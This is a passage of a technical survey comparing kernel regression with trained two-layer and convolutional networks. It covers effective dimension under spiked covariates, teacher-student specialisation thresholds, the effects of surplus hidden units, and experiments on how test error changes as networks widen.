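All of these results use inputs that vary equally in every direction. El Karoui warned that vectors from the standard random-matrix models are nearly perpendicular, which may not be true of real data. A second paper, *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010), studies data consisting of a signal plus noise. For a Gaussian kernel, under the paper's conditions, the eigenvectors with well-separated eigenvalues converge to those of the signal alone, so the kernel can keep the signal's nonlinear structure.

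Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out what such structure does to the staircase. In their spiked covariates model, the input has d₀ signal directions, where d₀ is much smaller than d. Each signal coordinate has variance s, which is larger than one, and all the other coordinates have variance one. The target depends only on the signal coordinates. The staircase then has the same form as before, but with d replaced by the effective dimension

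d_eff = max(d₀, d/s).

Kernel regression learns the target's degree-m part once n is well above (d_eff)ᵐ. To see why, suppose the signal directions carry only a small part of the input's total variance. A signal coordinate then counts s times as much as a non-signal coordinate in x·x′/d, so a product of m signal coordinates has an eigenvalue of order (s/d)ᵐ instead of (1/d)ᵐ. Detecting this product takes about (d/s)ᵐ examples. The regression also has to distinguish about d₀ᵐ such products, so d_eff cannot fall below d₀.

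For example, let d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. If s = 1, the effective dimension d_eff is 1,024, and learning quadratic terms takes on the order of d_eff², or a million, examples. If s = 8, d_eff is 128 and d_eff² is about 16,000. If s = 64, d_eff is 16 and d_eff² is 256, and the kernel does as well as one restricted to the 16 directions that matter. In the limit of large d, the variance ratio s must grow as a power of d to have this effect.

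Ghorbani and colleagues tested the theory at these values of d and d₀, with a target made of quadratic, cubic and quartic parts. They compared a network of width 4,096 with regression on the tangent kernel for sample sizes from 50 to 100,000. The kernel's error was substantially larger than the network's and rose quickly as s fell towards one. The kernel's error curves for different values of s nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, as the theorem predicts. The network's error also rose as s fell, though more slowly, and they do not explain why. These networks started from mean-field scaling, so the comparison does not show that a network of this width would beat the kernel under standard scaling.

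The model may explain why kernels often do nearly as well as networks on images. Most of the variation in an image, and most of the information about what it shows, is in its low spatial frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. The paper tests this explanation by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which makes the inputs vary more evenly across directions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each, a two-layer network and the kernel methods began with similar accuracy, but the kernel methods lost accuracy much faster as the noise grew.

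The paper gives figures for a smaller task, telling airplanes from cats after training on 10,000 grayscale images from CIFAR-10. Without noise, the network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than regression on the tangent kernel. With noise three times as large as the image, the gap was 4.5 points.

A second test kept the high frequencies unchanged and replaced the low ones with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied most in the low frequencies, but these no longer carried information about the label. Kernel accuracy again fell much faster than network accuracy, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The two tests are good evidence that kernels do well on images because the directions of large variance are also the informative ones. They do not show that images follow the spiked model, which Ghorbani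 and colleagues themselves call highly stylised.

In real data, the variance usually declines gradually from one direction to the next. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, studied Gaussian inputs whose j-th direction has variance proportional to j^(−α), and found that the effective dimension again determines the number of examples needed. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, derived precise error formulas for polynomial kernels on such data. For α between 0 and 1, the effective dimension grows as d^(1−α). If the target is sufficiently aligned with the directions of large variance, the kernel can learn its degree-m part once n is of order d^(m(1−α)). With α = 1/2, for example, the quadratic part needs on the order of d examples instead of d². For α above 1, the effective dimension stays finite as d grows.

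### Why more frozen features do no harm

A very wide network has far more parameters than training examples, so overfitting might explain why it does worse than a narrower one. We can check this with networks whose hidden units are frozen, because adding units to them doesn't change how they learn.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, 2023) studied ridge regression on k random features with n training samples. They derived a formula for the test error and proved that, under this formula, the error never rises as k or n grows if the ridge penalty is optimal for each k and n. The error strictly falls if the kernel can learn any part of the target. Infinite width is therefore best for a network whose hidden units stay frozen.

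A network with k random features has the kernel K_W, a noisy version of the limiting kernel K, and adding features reduces the noise. Whether widening the network lowers its error also depends on the penalty. In their 2019 simulations without a penalty, Ghorbani and colleagues saw the error peak where the number of parameters was close to the number of examples, so widening such a network towards that point can increase its error.

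The formula also shows why extra features cannot make up for the kernel's limits. It assigns each eigenfunction of the kernel a learnability between 0 and 1, the share of that function the regression recovers. The learnabilities add up to at most the smaller of n and k. Take d = 100 and n = 10,000, with inputs that vary equally in all directions. For a network with 1,000 frozen units, the total is at most 1,000, so the network can recover no more than a fifth of the quadratic functions on average. Widening the network can raise this limit only to 10,000, the number of examples. That could cover the constant, the 100 linear functions and the 5,050 quadratic ones, but it would leave fewer than 4,900 for the 171,700 cubic functions, an average of under 3 percent each.

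The proof applies to the error formula, which Simon and colleagues derived non-rigorously by treating the values of the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. The formula still predicted measured errors closely, both on synthetic data and for random ReLU features on 256 CIFAR-10 images, where the error at the best penalty fell steadily as k grew.

Students with frozen hidden units provide strong evidence that the number of parameters is not what makes very wide networks learn less. If the teacher has one hidden ReLU unit, and the number of samples n is well above the input dimension d but well below d², a frozen student improves with width, but its error cannot fall below 27 percent of the variance of the teacher's output. Training the hidden weights removes this limit, as the student with one hidden unit shows. But under standard scaling, widening a fully trained student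 at fixed n makes its hidden weights change less and less during training, and the limit returns.

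## How a small student finds the teacher's hidden units, and what surplus units cost

A network with few hidden units is far from the infinite-width limit, so training can turn its weight vectors towards the teacher's. The teacher's hidden layer has k₀d weights, so if its width k₀ stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, a sample size proportional to d supplies a fixed number of examples per weight. With that many examples, a rotation-invariant kernel can learn only the linear part of the target. A narrow student can learn the rest, but only above a threshold sample size. A student with more units than the teacher can also learn the whole target, though its surplus units may make it noisier or slower to train.

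### Overlaps between student and teacher

The theory replaces the individual weights with a small set of averages. Write wᵢ for the student's weight vectors and w*ⱼ for the teacher's. The overlaps are

Rᵢⱼ = wᵢ·w*ⱼ/d and Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d.

R measures how closely a student unit points along a teacher unit, and Q measures how similar two student units are. Physicists call such quantities order parameters. Together with the readout weights and the teacher's own overlaps, they determine the test error, because a new input affects the two outputs only through the k + k₀ numbers that the hidden units receive. For Gaussian inputs, these numbers are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. With d = 1,000, a student with four units and a teacher with two have 6,000 hidden weights between them, but only eight values of R and ten of Q.

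Much of this literature studies the committee machine, a two-layer network whose readout weights are equal and fixed, so training changes only the hidden weights. Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so the data can't determine which student unit should match which teacher unit. In the matched setting with few examples, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* recounts a similar symmetry that Schwarze and colleagues found in 1992, in a committee of three units that all had the same overlap with the teacher when the training set was small.

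In this early phase the student has learned the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, which gives the linear component of the target, but not the separate vectors. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, calculated the error of this state for the S-shaped activation function erf(z/√2). For a teacher with many units, the mean squared error is 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015, or 4.5 percent of the variance of the teacher's output. This error equals the variance of the activation function's non-linear part, so the student does no better than the best linear fit. For a teacher with two units it does slightly better, with an error of 3.5 percent.

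With more examples, each student unit comes to overlap mainly with one teacher unit. This specialisation lets the student learn the non-linear parts of the target.

### How many examples specialisation takes

In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) computed the threshold in the matched setting for a committee whose hidden units and output all take the sign of their input. They proved the formula for the optimal student under one unproven technical assumption. With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, specialisation begins at n = 2.04d. The best estimates of the two weight vectors are identical below this threshold, then separate above it as the error falls quickly. A single unit has no such transition, and neither does a network of linear units, because only the sum of its weight vectors affects the output.

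For a committee of k units, where k is large but still much smaller than d, the threshold is n = 7.65kd. A committee with 20 units and 1,000 input coordinates has 20,000 hidden weights, so its threshold is about 153,000 examples. With fewer examples, the optimal error stays near 0.28, compared with 0.5 for a student that has learned nothing. At the threshold the error drops abruptly, and it then decays roughly as 1.25kd/n.

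A calculation in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) shows most clearly why the factor k appears. A soft committee has smooth hidden units and a numerical output. Training includes random noise of strength 1/β, so a student's weights have probability proportional to exp(−βnE), where E is half the average squared training error. The calculation covers the case of very strong noise, where learning needs correspondingly more examples.

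Suppose that each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit exceeds its overlap with the others by Δ. For a wide committee, using the Hermite coefficients μₘ of the activation function, this lowers the error by

G(Δ) = Σ (μₘ²/m!)·Δᵐ, summed over m ≥ 2.

The sum has no linear term because the unspecialised student already has the linear part right. But specialised weights are rare: only a fraction of about (1 − Δ²)^(kd/2) of all weight settings has these overlaps. Specialisation wins if, for some Δ,

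βn·G(Δ) > (kd/2)·ln(1/(1 − Δ²)).

Under standard scaling, the output's variance does not grow with k, so G stays below a fixed value for any number of units. The right-hand side grows in proportion to kd, so n must as well. Each unit has d weights to be learned but contributes only 1/k of the output's variance.

The same inequality implies that specialisation begins with a jump. The function erf(z/√2) has no quadratic part, so for small Δ the left-hand side grows as Δ³ and the right-hand side as Δ², and turning slightly towards the teacher loses more than it gains. At the threshold, n = 69.1kd/β, Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.75. Biehl and colleagues found such a jump for three or more hidden units, but a gradual onset for two.

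ReLU has a quadratic part, G(Δ) ≈ Δ²/4π for small Δ, so both sides grow as Δ². The threshold is then n = 2πkd/β, and Δ rises from zero without a jump. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports this gradual onset, with specialisation growing as the square root of the distance from the threshold.

These thresholds belong to the joint-widening comparison, because the teacher has as many units as the student. A wider matched student needs more examples because its teacher has more weights to find, so the result does not show that surplus width is harmful. (When k is itself proportional to d, kd is of order d², a case that needs separate treatment.)

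### Whether training reaches the specialised state

An efficient algorithm may fail to find the specialised weights even with enough examples. In the wide soft committee, the unspecialised state remains stable against small changes until n reaches 4πk²d/β, a factor of order k beyond the threshold. Aubin and colleagues found the same growth for approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight. In a wide sign committee, the algorithm's error stays at 0.28 until n is at least of order k²d. Many researchers believe that no efficient algorithm does better in this setting, but nobody has proved it.

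More recently, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, used ordinary gradient descent to train matched soft committees with k = 10 and d = 500 on noise-free numerical labels. In their theory, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at one example per weight. Gradient descent from random weights specialised at about 2.3 examples per weight (11,500 examples) for ReLU units and 2.5 (12,500 examples) for erf units. By comparison, a rotation-invariant kernel would have to learn the erf teacher's first non-linear component, which is cubic, among 21 million cubic terms.

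This experiment does not test whether the practical threshold grows as k or as k². At k = 10, a threshold of 23d equals both 2.3kd and 0.23k²d.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also report that, below the threshold and with a small weight penalty, students that start from different random weights and train on the same data come to resemble one another but not the teacher. They call this memorisation. So a student's hidden units can respond to the labels without moving towards the teacher's. A stronger penalty can instead keep the student in the symmetric state, where the test error is lower.

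### A four-unit network against kernels

*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) compares a narrow network against frozen features and kernels. The task has no teacher network. Each input comes from one of four Gaussian clouds, whose centres form a square around the origin in the plane of the first two coordinates. Opposite corners share a label, so no straight line separates the two classes. The other d − 2 coordinates contain only noise.

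The natural benchmark is an oracle that is given the four centres and labels each input by the nearest one. If the centres are at distance one from the origin and the noise has variance 0.1 in each coordinate, the oracle misclassifies the 2.5 percent of inputs that the noise moves into a neighbouring quadrant.

The network had four ReLU units, and both layers were trained by online gradient descent, which takes one small step on each new example and never reuses it. As in the teacher-student case, a few overlaps describe the network, but here they are between its weight vectors and the cloud centres. Refinetti and colleagues derived equations for how these overlaps change with n/d and checked them against simulations at d = 1,000. The final error was close to the oracle's at every noise level they tried. In a simulation with eight units, the weight vectors turned towards the four centres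 and were closest to them at about n = 300d. They then drifted away slightly, because training minimised the squared error rather than the number of misclassified points.

A network with k frozen random units failed on the same task. For large d, its error depends on the noise level and the sizes only through

(standard deviation of the noise) × √d / min(k, n)^(1/4),

and approaches the 50 percent of random guessing as this quantity grows. If n is proportional to d, the quantity grows as d^(1/4), even with infinitely many frozen units. Keeping it bounded takes on the order of d² units and d² examples, or a million of each at d = 1,000.

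The frozen units fail because moving from one cloud centre to another changes a random unit's input by only about 1/√d, while the noise changes it by an amount of order one. Over a range of 1/√d the activation function is almost a straight line, so the frozen layer maps the four centres to another crossed pattern, which a linear readout still cannot separate. Kernels fail for the same reason. This agrees with the staircase, since the label depends on the product of two coordinates and a kernel needs about d² examples to learn quadratic terms.

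When Refinetti and colleagues moved the centres apart in proportion to √d while holding the noise fixed, the frozen features also succeeded. The network's advantage therefore depends on the clouds being close together relative to the total noise, which also makes the task harder.

The comparison omits the time the network needs for its initial search for the centres. Random initial weights overlap with the centres by only about 1/√d, so for large d the network needs extra time to increase this overlap. The equations start after the overlap has become appreciable. They show that the network then needs a number of examples proportional to d, but they do not give the length of the initial search.

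Refinetti and colleagues also added units beyond the four the task requires. They ran 20 simulations at each width, with d = 800 and a fixed training time. Wider networks were more likely to reach the near-oracle solution within that time, but the networks that reached it had about the same error at every width. The paper describes this as faster convergence without better final performance.

Refinetti and colleagues leave the cause open, but spare units may help by making it more likely that every centre is covered, without changing the best solution. If each unit turned towards one of the four centres at random, four units would cover all the centres in 9 percent of runs, eight units in 62 percent and ten in 78 percent. These figures are not predictions, because real units influence one another.

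The best number of spare units may also depend on the target. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, 2026) likewise measures how often training reaches the global minimum, and finds that this success rate depends on how the teacher's units are arranged. Training the readout faster and the hidden units' biases more slowly raised the success rate.

### Surplus units and noisy labels

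In the fixed-teacher comparison, a student with k > k₀ can represent the teacher exactly with k₀ units, leaving k − k₀ surplus. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) studied what the surplus units do under online gradient descent in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*. They proved that, for smooth bounded activation functions, a closed set of differential equations describes the overlaps when d is large. These equations, which several physicists had derived heuristically in the 1990s, apply to any fixed k and k₀.

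Goldt and colleagues first trained only the hidden weights, with every readout weight fixed at one. If the labels have no noise, the error eventually falls to zero even for students with surplus units. With noise of variance λ and a small learning rate η, training on endless new examples leaves a final error of

(ηλ/2π) · [(k − k₀) + k₀/√3],

where the error is half the average squared difference from the teacher's noise-free output and the units compute erf(z/√2). For a teacher with one unit, a student with ten ends with about 17 times the error of a matched student.

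Both terms in the bracket come from label noise. Each noisy label pushes the weights slightly off target, so they keep fluctuating around their best values, which adds a variance of ηλ/2 to the input of every hidden unit. The effect on the output depends on the slope of the activation function. A surplus unit has weights near zero, so its input stays where erf is steepest, and it contributes ηλ/2π to the error. A unit that matches the teacher often receives larger inputs, where the curve is flatter, so its contribution is smaller by a factor of √3.

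Error also increased with width in simulations of ReLU networks and in linear networks, even though linear units cannot specialise. The increase persisted when Goldt and colleagues averaged each step over several examples or replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits. Penalising large weights did not help a student with surplus units. Reducing the learning rate as 1/k limited the increase but did not remove it, and a smaller learning rate requires more examples. When students reused a small training set, however, the best student had more units than the teacher. Surplus units therefore did harm in this experiment only when the supply of data was large or endless.

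Training the readout weights as well reversed the result for erf units. For a teacher with one unit and readout weight v*, the final error at small learning rates is

ηλv*² / (2√3πk),

so a ten-unit student now ends with a tenth of the matched student's error.

The overlaps in one run with k₀ = 2 and k = 5 show why. Two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and the readout weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's readout weight. Each group therefore averaged several noisy estimates of one teacher unit, which reduced the noise. Very wide students sometimes stalled for a long time with their units unevenly divided between the teacher units.

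The final error of ReLU and linear networks, however, stayed about constant as k grew. Goldt and colleagues also fixed the student's readout weights at 1/k and the teacher's at 1/k₀. The error then fell with width, because smaller readout weights reduce the effective learning rate of the hidden layer. Richert and colleagues used a similar normalisation with erf units and found that the final error was roughly proportional to 1/k for students with two, four and six units.

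| Weights that train | erf units | ReLU or linear units |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights, with readout weights fixed at 1 | final error rises with k | rises with k |
| Both layers | falls with k | stays about constant |
| Hidden weights, with readout weights fixed in proportion to 1/k | falls with k | falls with k |

The table covers noisy labels, a fixed teacher and an otherwise fixed learning rate. Surplus units can help or hurt, depending on the choice of readout weights, so this experiment gives no general reason to prefer a narrow student.

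### Surplus units and slow convergence

Surplus units also slow learning, even without noise. Richert and colleagues compared students of different widths learning from a teacher with two units. After specialisation, the matched student's error fell exponentially, while the wider students' errors fell exponentially at first but then only as 1/n². The wider students also took longer to leave the unspecialised state, by a factor proportional to k. Scaling the learning rate up with k removed this delay but not the slow final decay.

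The slow decay of the error comes from pairs of student units that share a teacher unit. If the two weight vectors tilt away from the teacher's by a small amount δ in opposite directions, the changes in their outputs cancel to first order in δ. The remaining change is of order δ², so the squared error is of order δ⁴ and its gradient is of order δ³. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the tilt at a rate proportional to δ³, which gives δ ∝ 1/√n and an error proportional to 1/n². A matched student has no such pair, so its error is quadratic in every small deviation and gradient descent reduces it exponentially fast.

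Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved a similar result for a teacher with one ReLU unit. The student's output is the plain sum of its ReLU units. Gradient descent trains it from small random weights on the exact average error over all Gaussian inputs, not on a finite sample. The error falls exponentially with training time T if the student has one unit, but only as 1/T³ if it has two or more. Xu and Du proved that the error in the second case falls at least this fast under gradient descent and no faster under the continuous-time version, both with high probability over the initial weights.

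The exponent differs from Richert and colleagues' because ReLU has a kink. If two student units tilt by δ in opposite directions, their sum differs from the teacher's output only for inputs near the kink. These are a fraction of order δ of all inputs, and the difference there is also of order δ, so the average squared error is of order δ³. The tilt then shrinks as 1/T and the error as 1/T³.

To reduce the error by a further factor of 1,000, the matched student needs a fixed amount of extra training, while the student with surplus units needs ten times the training it has had so far. This difference can matter for a very precise fit, but matters much less if a moderate error is enough. One extra unit is enough to change the rate, and adding more does not change the power of T with which the error falls.

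The slowdown depends on the training algorithm as well as the width. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) studies a related problem, fitting a mixture of Gaussians with more components than necessary. Interleaving ordinary gradient steps with steps of a specially chosen length restored nearly exponential convergence. For two-layer networks, *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) proves that a suitable training procedure with a weight penalty recovers the teacher in polynomial time. As the error goes to zero, every student unit either aligns with a teacher unit or vanishes. The required width depends on the target but not on the desired accuracy.

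### Why these costs differ from the fixed-kernel effect

In all these experiments, the student's hidden units change substantially during training. In Richert and colleagues' four-unit student, no unit is initially aligned with one of the two teacher units more than the other, but by the end two units are aligned with each. In the kernel limit, by contrast, the hidden units barely change. The theory of narrow networks holds the width k fixed while n and d grow, so the network never becomes wide enough to suppress this change.

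A kernel student's error cannot fall below the staircase level for its sample size, even with noiseless labels and training run to completion. The error of Xu and Du's student, by contrast, goes to zero with more training. The extra error in Goldt and colleagues' soft committees is proportional to the noise and the learning rate, so reducing either reduces it.

Test error after a fixed training time can rise with width in a similar way in each case. Training longer, lowering the learning rate and measuring the overlaps would help to distinguish the cases.

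## Measured test error as networks get wider

Under standard scaling, a network's test error approaches that of its limiting kernel as the width grows. Widening a network must therefore eventually raise its error if it does better than the kernel, and lower it if it does worse. Experiments are needed to find which case applies to a given task and, if the error rises, at what width it starts to do so.

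Most of the experiments here use real data, so they have no teacher and no known Bayes-optimal error. They still resemble the fixed-teacher comparison, because the target and the training set stay the same while the network widens. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that were small for the time.

### A linear network with a known teacher

When writing *Why bigger is not always better* (2020), Aitchison knew of no report that widening a network had made it classify worse. But infinitely wide Bayesian networks performed much worse than finite networks trained by gradient descent, so performance had to start falling at some width. Aitchison looked for this decline in a very small Bayesian network with four inputs, k linear hidden units and ten outputs.

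A teacher network of the same form as the student, with one, two or four hidden units, labelled 20 training inputs. For each student width, Aitchison estimated the model evidence, the probability of the training labels under the student's prior. Evidence and test performance were both best when the student had the same width as the teacher. This must hold on average, because a Bayesian student that matches its teacher is optimal.

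The example is more useful for its explanation of the decline. Let X be the 20 × 4 table of inputs and W the 4 × k matrix of first-layer weights. With W held fixed, the network's kernel K_W on the training inputs is

(1/k) · XWWᵀXᵀ.

The first-layer weights act as adjustable parameters of a kernel. As k grows, WWᵀ/k tends to a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, and the network becomes ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

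With a one-unit teacher, for example, all ten outputs are multiples of the same weighted sum of the inputs. A narrow student can use all ten outputs to find that sum, but an infinitely wide student fits each output separately, so it estimates 40 coefficients to reproduce a teacher with 14 weights.

Aitchison also tried two teachers that no student matched. One received the inputs multiplied by 100, and the other received only the first input coordinate, while the students received the original inputs. Performance again peaked at a finite width. The first case is weak evidence against fixed kernels, because the labels were about 100 times larger than the prior allowed for, and rescaling the kernel would correct much of that. The second is more convincing, because rescaling a kernel cannot make it depend on the first coordinate alone.

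### Bayesian networks on small data sets

Pleiss and Cunningham ran a similar test with nonlinear networks on six real regression tasks, with 231 to 1,000 training examples and 4 to 26 input coordinates. They used a slow but accurate sampling method to keep errors in approximating the posterior from distorting the comparison. Two-layer networks usually predicted best with 8 to 16 hidden units, as measured by the probability they assigned to the test labels. Wider networks did worse and approached the Gaussian-process limit.

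Pleiss and Cunningham also tested whether lost adaptation causes the decline. They drew hidden weights from the posterior, formed the kernel K_W, and computed how probable the training labels were under it. This probability was also highest at 8 to 16 units, then fell to its value under the limiting kernel. They had tuned the prior to suit the infinite-width limit, which should have favoured the wide networks. The result is strong evidence that lost adaptation causes the decline in Bayesian networks, though only for small data sets.

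### Why the L2 penalty matters

Most networks are trained to a single setting of the weights. L2 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Minimising the total gives the most probable weights given the training data and a Gaussian prior, so Pleiss and Cunningham expected L2-regularised networks to behave like Bayesian ones.

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers, trained on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits with a penalty λ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Accuracy typically peaked at a width of about 1,000 and then fell under the larger penalties, while wider networks tended to do better under the smaller ones. The smaller penalties also tended to give higher accuracy overall, so anyone who tuned the penalty for this task would probably have seen little harm from width.

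They also found a peak on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The width of these networks is the number of such sets, called channels, in a layer. Networks with 8 and 14 layers, trained with λ = 10⁻⁴, did best at widths of about 500 to 1,000.

These experiments held λ fixed as the width grew, which may have caused some of the decline. Consider a two-layer ReLU network under standard scaling that must represent the function c·σ(u·x/√d), where u has length one. A single hidden unit can do so if its readout weight times the length of its weight vector equals c√k. The smallest possible penalty is then 2λc√k, and splitting the function across several units does not reduce it. The minimum penalty for the same function is therefore ten times as large at width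 10,000 as at width 100. With a fixed λ, a very wide network may do worse because the penalty shrinks its output too much, whether or not its hidden units still adapt.

A Bayesian average avoids this problem because it accounts for both how probable each weight setting is and how many settings produce each function. This mattered in Aitchison's analysis of deep linear networks, where the most probable weights adapted to the labels at every width, while weights sampled from the posterior came to depend mainly on the prior as the width grew. Repeating the MNIST experiment with λ tuned separately at each width would help distinguish excessive shrinkage from lost adaptation.

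*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies fully Bayesian networks with one hidden layer on regression tasks made from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Its theory predicts that increasing the magnitude of the Gaussian prior lowers the test error at every width and makes the error depend less on width. Numerical experiments agreed with the second prediction.

### Convolutional networks that approach their kernel

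*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) has the clearest measurements of the decline in networks trained by gradient descent. Vyas et al. used standard scaling and trained each network and its tangent kernels with the same optimiser, so all of them had the same infinite-width limit. Every network could fit its training data perfectly, so insufficient capacity can't explain the differences between widths.

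The first task was to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images, with 4,000 training examples. As the width grew from 16 to 1,024 channels, the network's test error fell at first and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues also tested the kernel obtained by freezing each finite network's gradients at their starting values. Its error fell steadily with width towards the same limit.

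In the second task, networks classified the digit in a photograph of a house number as odd or even. Because there were only 1,000 training examples, Vyas and colleagues could train networks with widths up to 4,096, and the deterioration was stronger.

They also measured how fast the error fell with more data on the first task, by fitting it to a power law n^(−β).

| Model | β |
|---|---|
| Network, width 16 | 0.276 |
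| Network, width 64 | 0.307 |
| Network, width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 |
| Tangent kernel of the untrained width-64 network | 0.185 |

At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the error of the width-64 network to 49 percent of its previous value, and that of the infinite-width kernel to 61 percent. Even the network with 1,024 channels improved with data considerably faster than the kernel, which suggests that the width at which a network starts to behave like its kernel increases with the sample size. The advantage over the kernel remained when the learning rate was tripled or divided by ten, with exponents of 0.333 and 0.262 respectively.

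To find the source of the advantage, Vyas and colleagues computed the tangent kernel again after training. Kernel regression with this adapted kernel on the same data had almost the same error as the network, so the change in the kernel during training was enough to account for the network's better performance. The adapted kernel also kept improving as they trained the network on more images, up to about a million.

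### How wide a network must be

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked when a finite network is close enough to the infinite-width limit for kernel theory to apply. One of their tests is whether the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to its weights stays nearly constant over the distance that training might move the weights. If it does, theory guarantees that natural gradient descent converges quickly.

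In a two-layer ReLU network with only 16 training points in two dimensions, the relative change in the gradient exceeded the permitted amount even at a width of ten million. According to the theory, the change shrinks only as k^(−1/6), where k is the width, so halving it takes 64 times the width. In a ten-layer convolutional network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large at every width that was feasible to test, and it grew with more data.

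This condition is sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary, so a network may not need more than ten million units for its test error to resemble the kernel's. The condition covers all weight changes of a given size, including ones that training would never make. The test error of the convolutional networks in Vyas and colleagues' experiments was already moving towards the kernel's at widths of about a thousand.

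In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. In two-layer networks, the relative movement approached zero as the width grew. In convolutional networks trained to high accuracy, it stayed large even at widths beyond those in common use. Such convolutional networks are far from the kernel limit, so any harm from reaching it would be hard to observe in them.

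Approaching the limit can also help. The wider two-layer networks forgot less of the earlier tasks and had higher average accuracy across all tasks.

### When the infinite network wins on images

The broadest comparison is in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), and much of it favours large width. They trained fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the convolutional networks ended with pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions before the readout. The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks under standard scaling.

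| Model | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, small learning rate | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| One network with L2 penalty, tuned learning rate and early stopping | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| Average of 64 networks, small learning rate | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| Infinite width, tangent kernel | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Infinite width, Bayesian kernel | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

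For fully connected networks, the infinite-width kernels were about 12 percentage points more accurate than a single network, and still about 3 points more accurate after tuning. The gap is mostly due to variance between random initialisations. Each initialisation leads to a somewhat different prediction, and the expected squared error of one network equals the error of the average prediction plus the variance around it. Averaging 64 networks removed most of this variance and brought the accuracy almost level with the kernels. Accuracy also rose steadily with width. Adapting the hidden units brought no visible benefit on this task, so widening helped mainly by making predictions less random.

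Convolutional networks with pooling beat their kernels even without averaging, and their accuracy rose with width over the range Lee and colleagues tested. A network trained with a small learning rate must approach the kernel's lower accuracy as its width grows, so any decline must come at widths larger than those tested. The networks' advantage over the kernels also depended on how the images were prepared. Reducing correlations between pixels raised the tangent kernel's accuracy to 83.2 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for a single network.

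Without pooling, convolutional networks under standard scaling did best at an intermediate width. Every network had more than enough parameters to fit its data, so this was not the familiar error peak that occurs when a network has barely enough. A likely cause is that, as they widen, these networks lose the benefit of using the same weights at every image position. In the infinite-width limit without pooling, this sharing has no effect on the predictions. Lee and colleagues found that regularisation and early stopping helped these networks greatly, and most at moderate width. With pooling, shifting the image barely changes the kernel, so even an infinite network retains some benefit from the convolutional design.

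### When adapting the hidden units makes predictions worse

Random variation between networks only partly explains why kernels can have lower test error than networks on images. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) compared the tangent kernel with an infinitely wide network under mean-field scaling, which lets the hidden units adapt. Both models have infinite width, so this comparison isolates the effect of feature learning. The researchers approximated the adapting network by averaging the predictions of fully connected networks of width 1,000. This average had a higher test error than the kernel on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

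To explain this result, they analysed two-layer ReLU networks that learn a random target function from noiseless labels. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target has no preferred direction. With a very small weight penalty, the adapting network concentrates its weights on at most n distinct hidden directions. A sum of so few ReLU units has sharp bends, while the kernel's prediction is smoother. If the target is smooth enough, the test error falls as n^(−β), with

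β = 2d/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel,

β = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for the adapting network.

For d = 5, ten times as much data divides the kernel's error by about 320 and the adapting network's by about 56. For sufficiently rough targets, both errors fall with the same exponent as data grows. Petrini and colleagues derived these exponents with a partly heuristic argument, and simulations with d between 2 and 5 supported them.

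The target here, like a very wide random teacher, is drawn from a Gaussian process whose distribution doesn't change when the inputs are rotated, so regression with the matching kernel is Bayes-optimal. The tangent kernel has the same symmetry, though it isn't an exact match. When the target depends on only one input coordinate, feature learning gives lower test error than the tangent kernel.

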